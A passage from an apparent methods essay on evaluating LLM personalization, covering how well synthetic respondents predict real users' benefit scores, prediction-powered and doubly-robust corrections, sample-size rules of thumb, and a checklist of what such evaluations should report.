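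A better model might not help much if it has only a coarse profile to work with. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes 14,000 synthetic respondents, each built from the attributes of one person in a European survey. Their answers tracked the typical answer for a profile fairly well but barely tracked that person's own answers. Real people's answers correlated at only 0.44 with the estimated typical answer for their profile, so even a model that predicted these typical answers perfectly would only reduce the number of users needed from 196 to 159.

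These correlations are for survey answers, but the relevant correlation here is for benefit scores. Chen, Guo and Li point out that the two can differ a lot. For example, predicting a user's leniency doesn't help to predict benefit. Noise in the real scores also lowers the correlation. In the running example, with 14 prompts per user, even a perfect prediction of true benefit would correlate at only 0.78 with users' average scores.

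The gains in practice have been modest. Hullman and colleagues cite a study that combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. The result was at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions, an improvement of 13%. In two large social surveys, the improvement was up to 14%. Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have collected enough human data to measure the bias would be just as happy using that data alone. In personalization, they often will be, because an extra 13% may mean recruiting 25 more people.

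With few real users, the correction can make the estimate worse, because the developer has to estimate the best weight from the same small sample. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that the correlation must exceed 1/√(n/2 − 2) for the correction to help with n real users. A correlation of 0.2 therefore helps only with more than 54 real users. A pilot with 40 users is too small to show whether the correlation is high enough, since an estimate of 0.2 would have an interval from about −0.1 to 0.5.

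If only a few real users are available, Bang and colleagues suggest a simpler way to combine them with a simulation. A simulation worth r respondents is weighted in the average as r additional people. In their tests on surveys, this made 20 real respondents as informative as 43. The same simulation would also add about 23 respondents to a study of 200, but there they would matter much less. Unlike prediction-powered inference, this method leaves some of the simulation's bias in the estimate, so it is better suited to early development than to a published claim.

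Neither method corrects for unrepresentative volunteers. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) showed in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* that standard prediction-powered intervals often miss the true average when the human raters differ from the target population. Their alternative reweights the raters' prediction errors to match the target population before subtracting them. It gives valid results if either the weights or the predictions are good enough. In tests on partly simulated data, including some based on PRISM, it tolerated more sampling bias than existing methods. But it assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would give the same ratings on average, whether or not they volunteered, so it fails if unrecorded enthusiasm affects benefit.

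### What to report

Many papers leave out what a reader would need to check any of this. In Anand's audit of 628 papers, no more than a fifth stated whether the researchers had run the evaluation more than once, and between 46% and 67% reported any uncertainty, depending on whether people or language models coded the papers. A personalization evaluation should report:

- the claim, the population it covers, and how the researchers found the users
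- the number of distinct users, prompts per user, sessions and raters, as separate figures, and which prompts users shared
- the smallest benefit of interest, and the benefit that the design could detect
- which facets are fixed (in Kishore's example, treating the three judge models as fixed raises the coefficient from 0.93 to 0.98, but the result then applies only to those three)
- the statistical model and every variance component, with its interval
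- the average benefit, with a standard error that allows for differences between users and, if users shared prompts, between prompts
- any weights, and the population figures behind them
- for synthetic users, where their preferences came from, and how well their benefit scores predict those of real people
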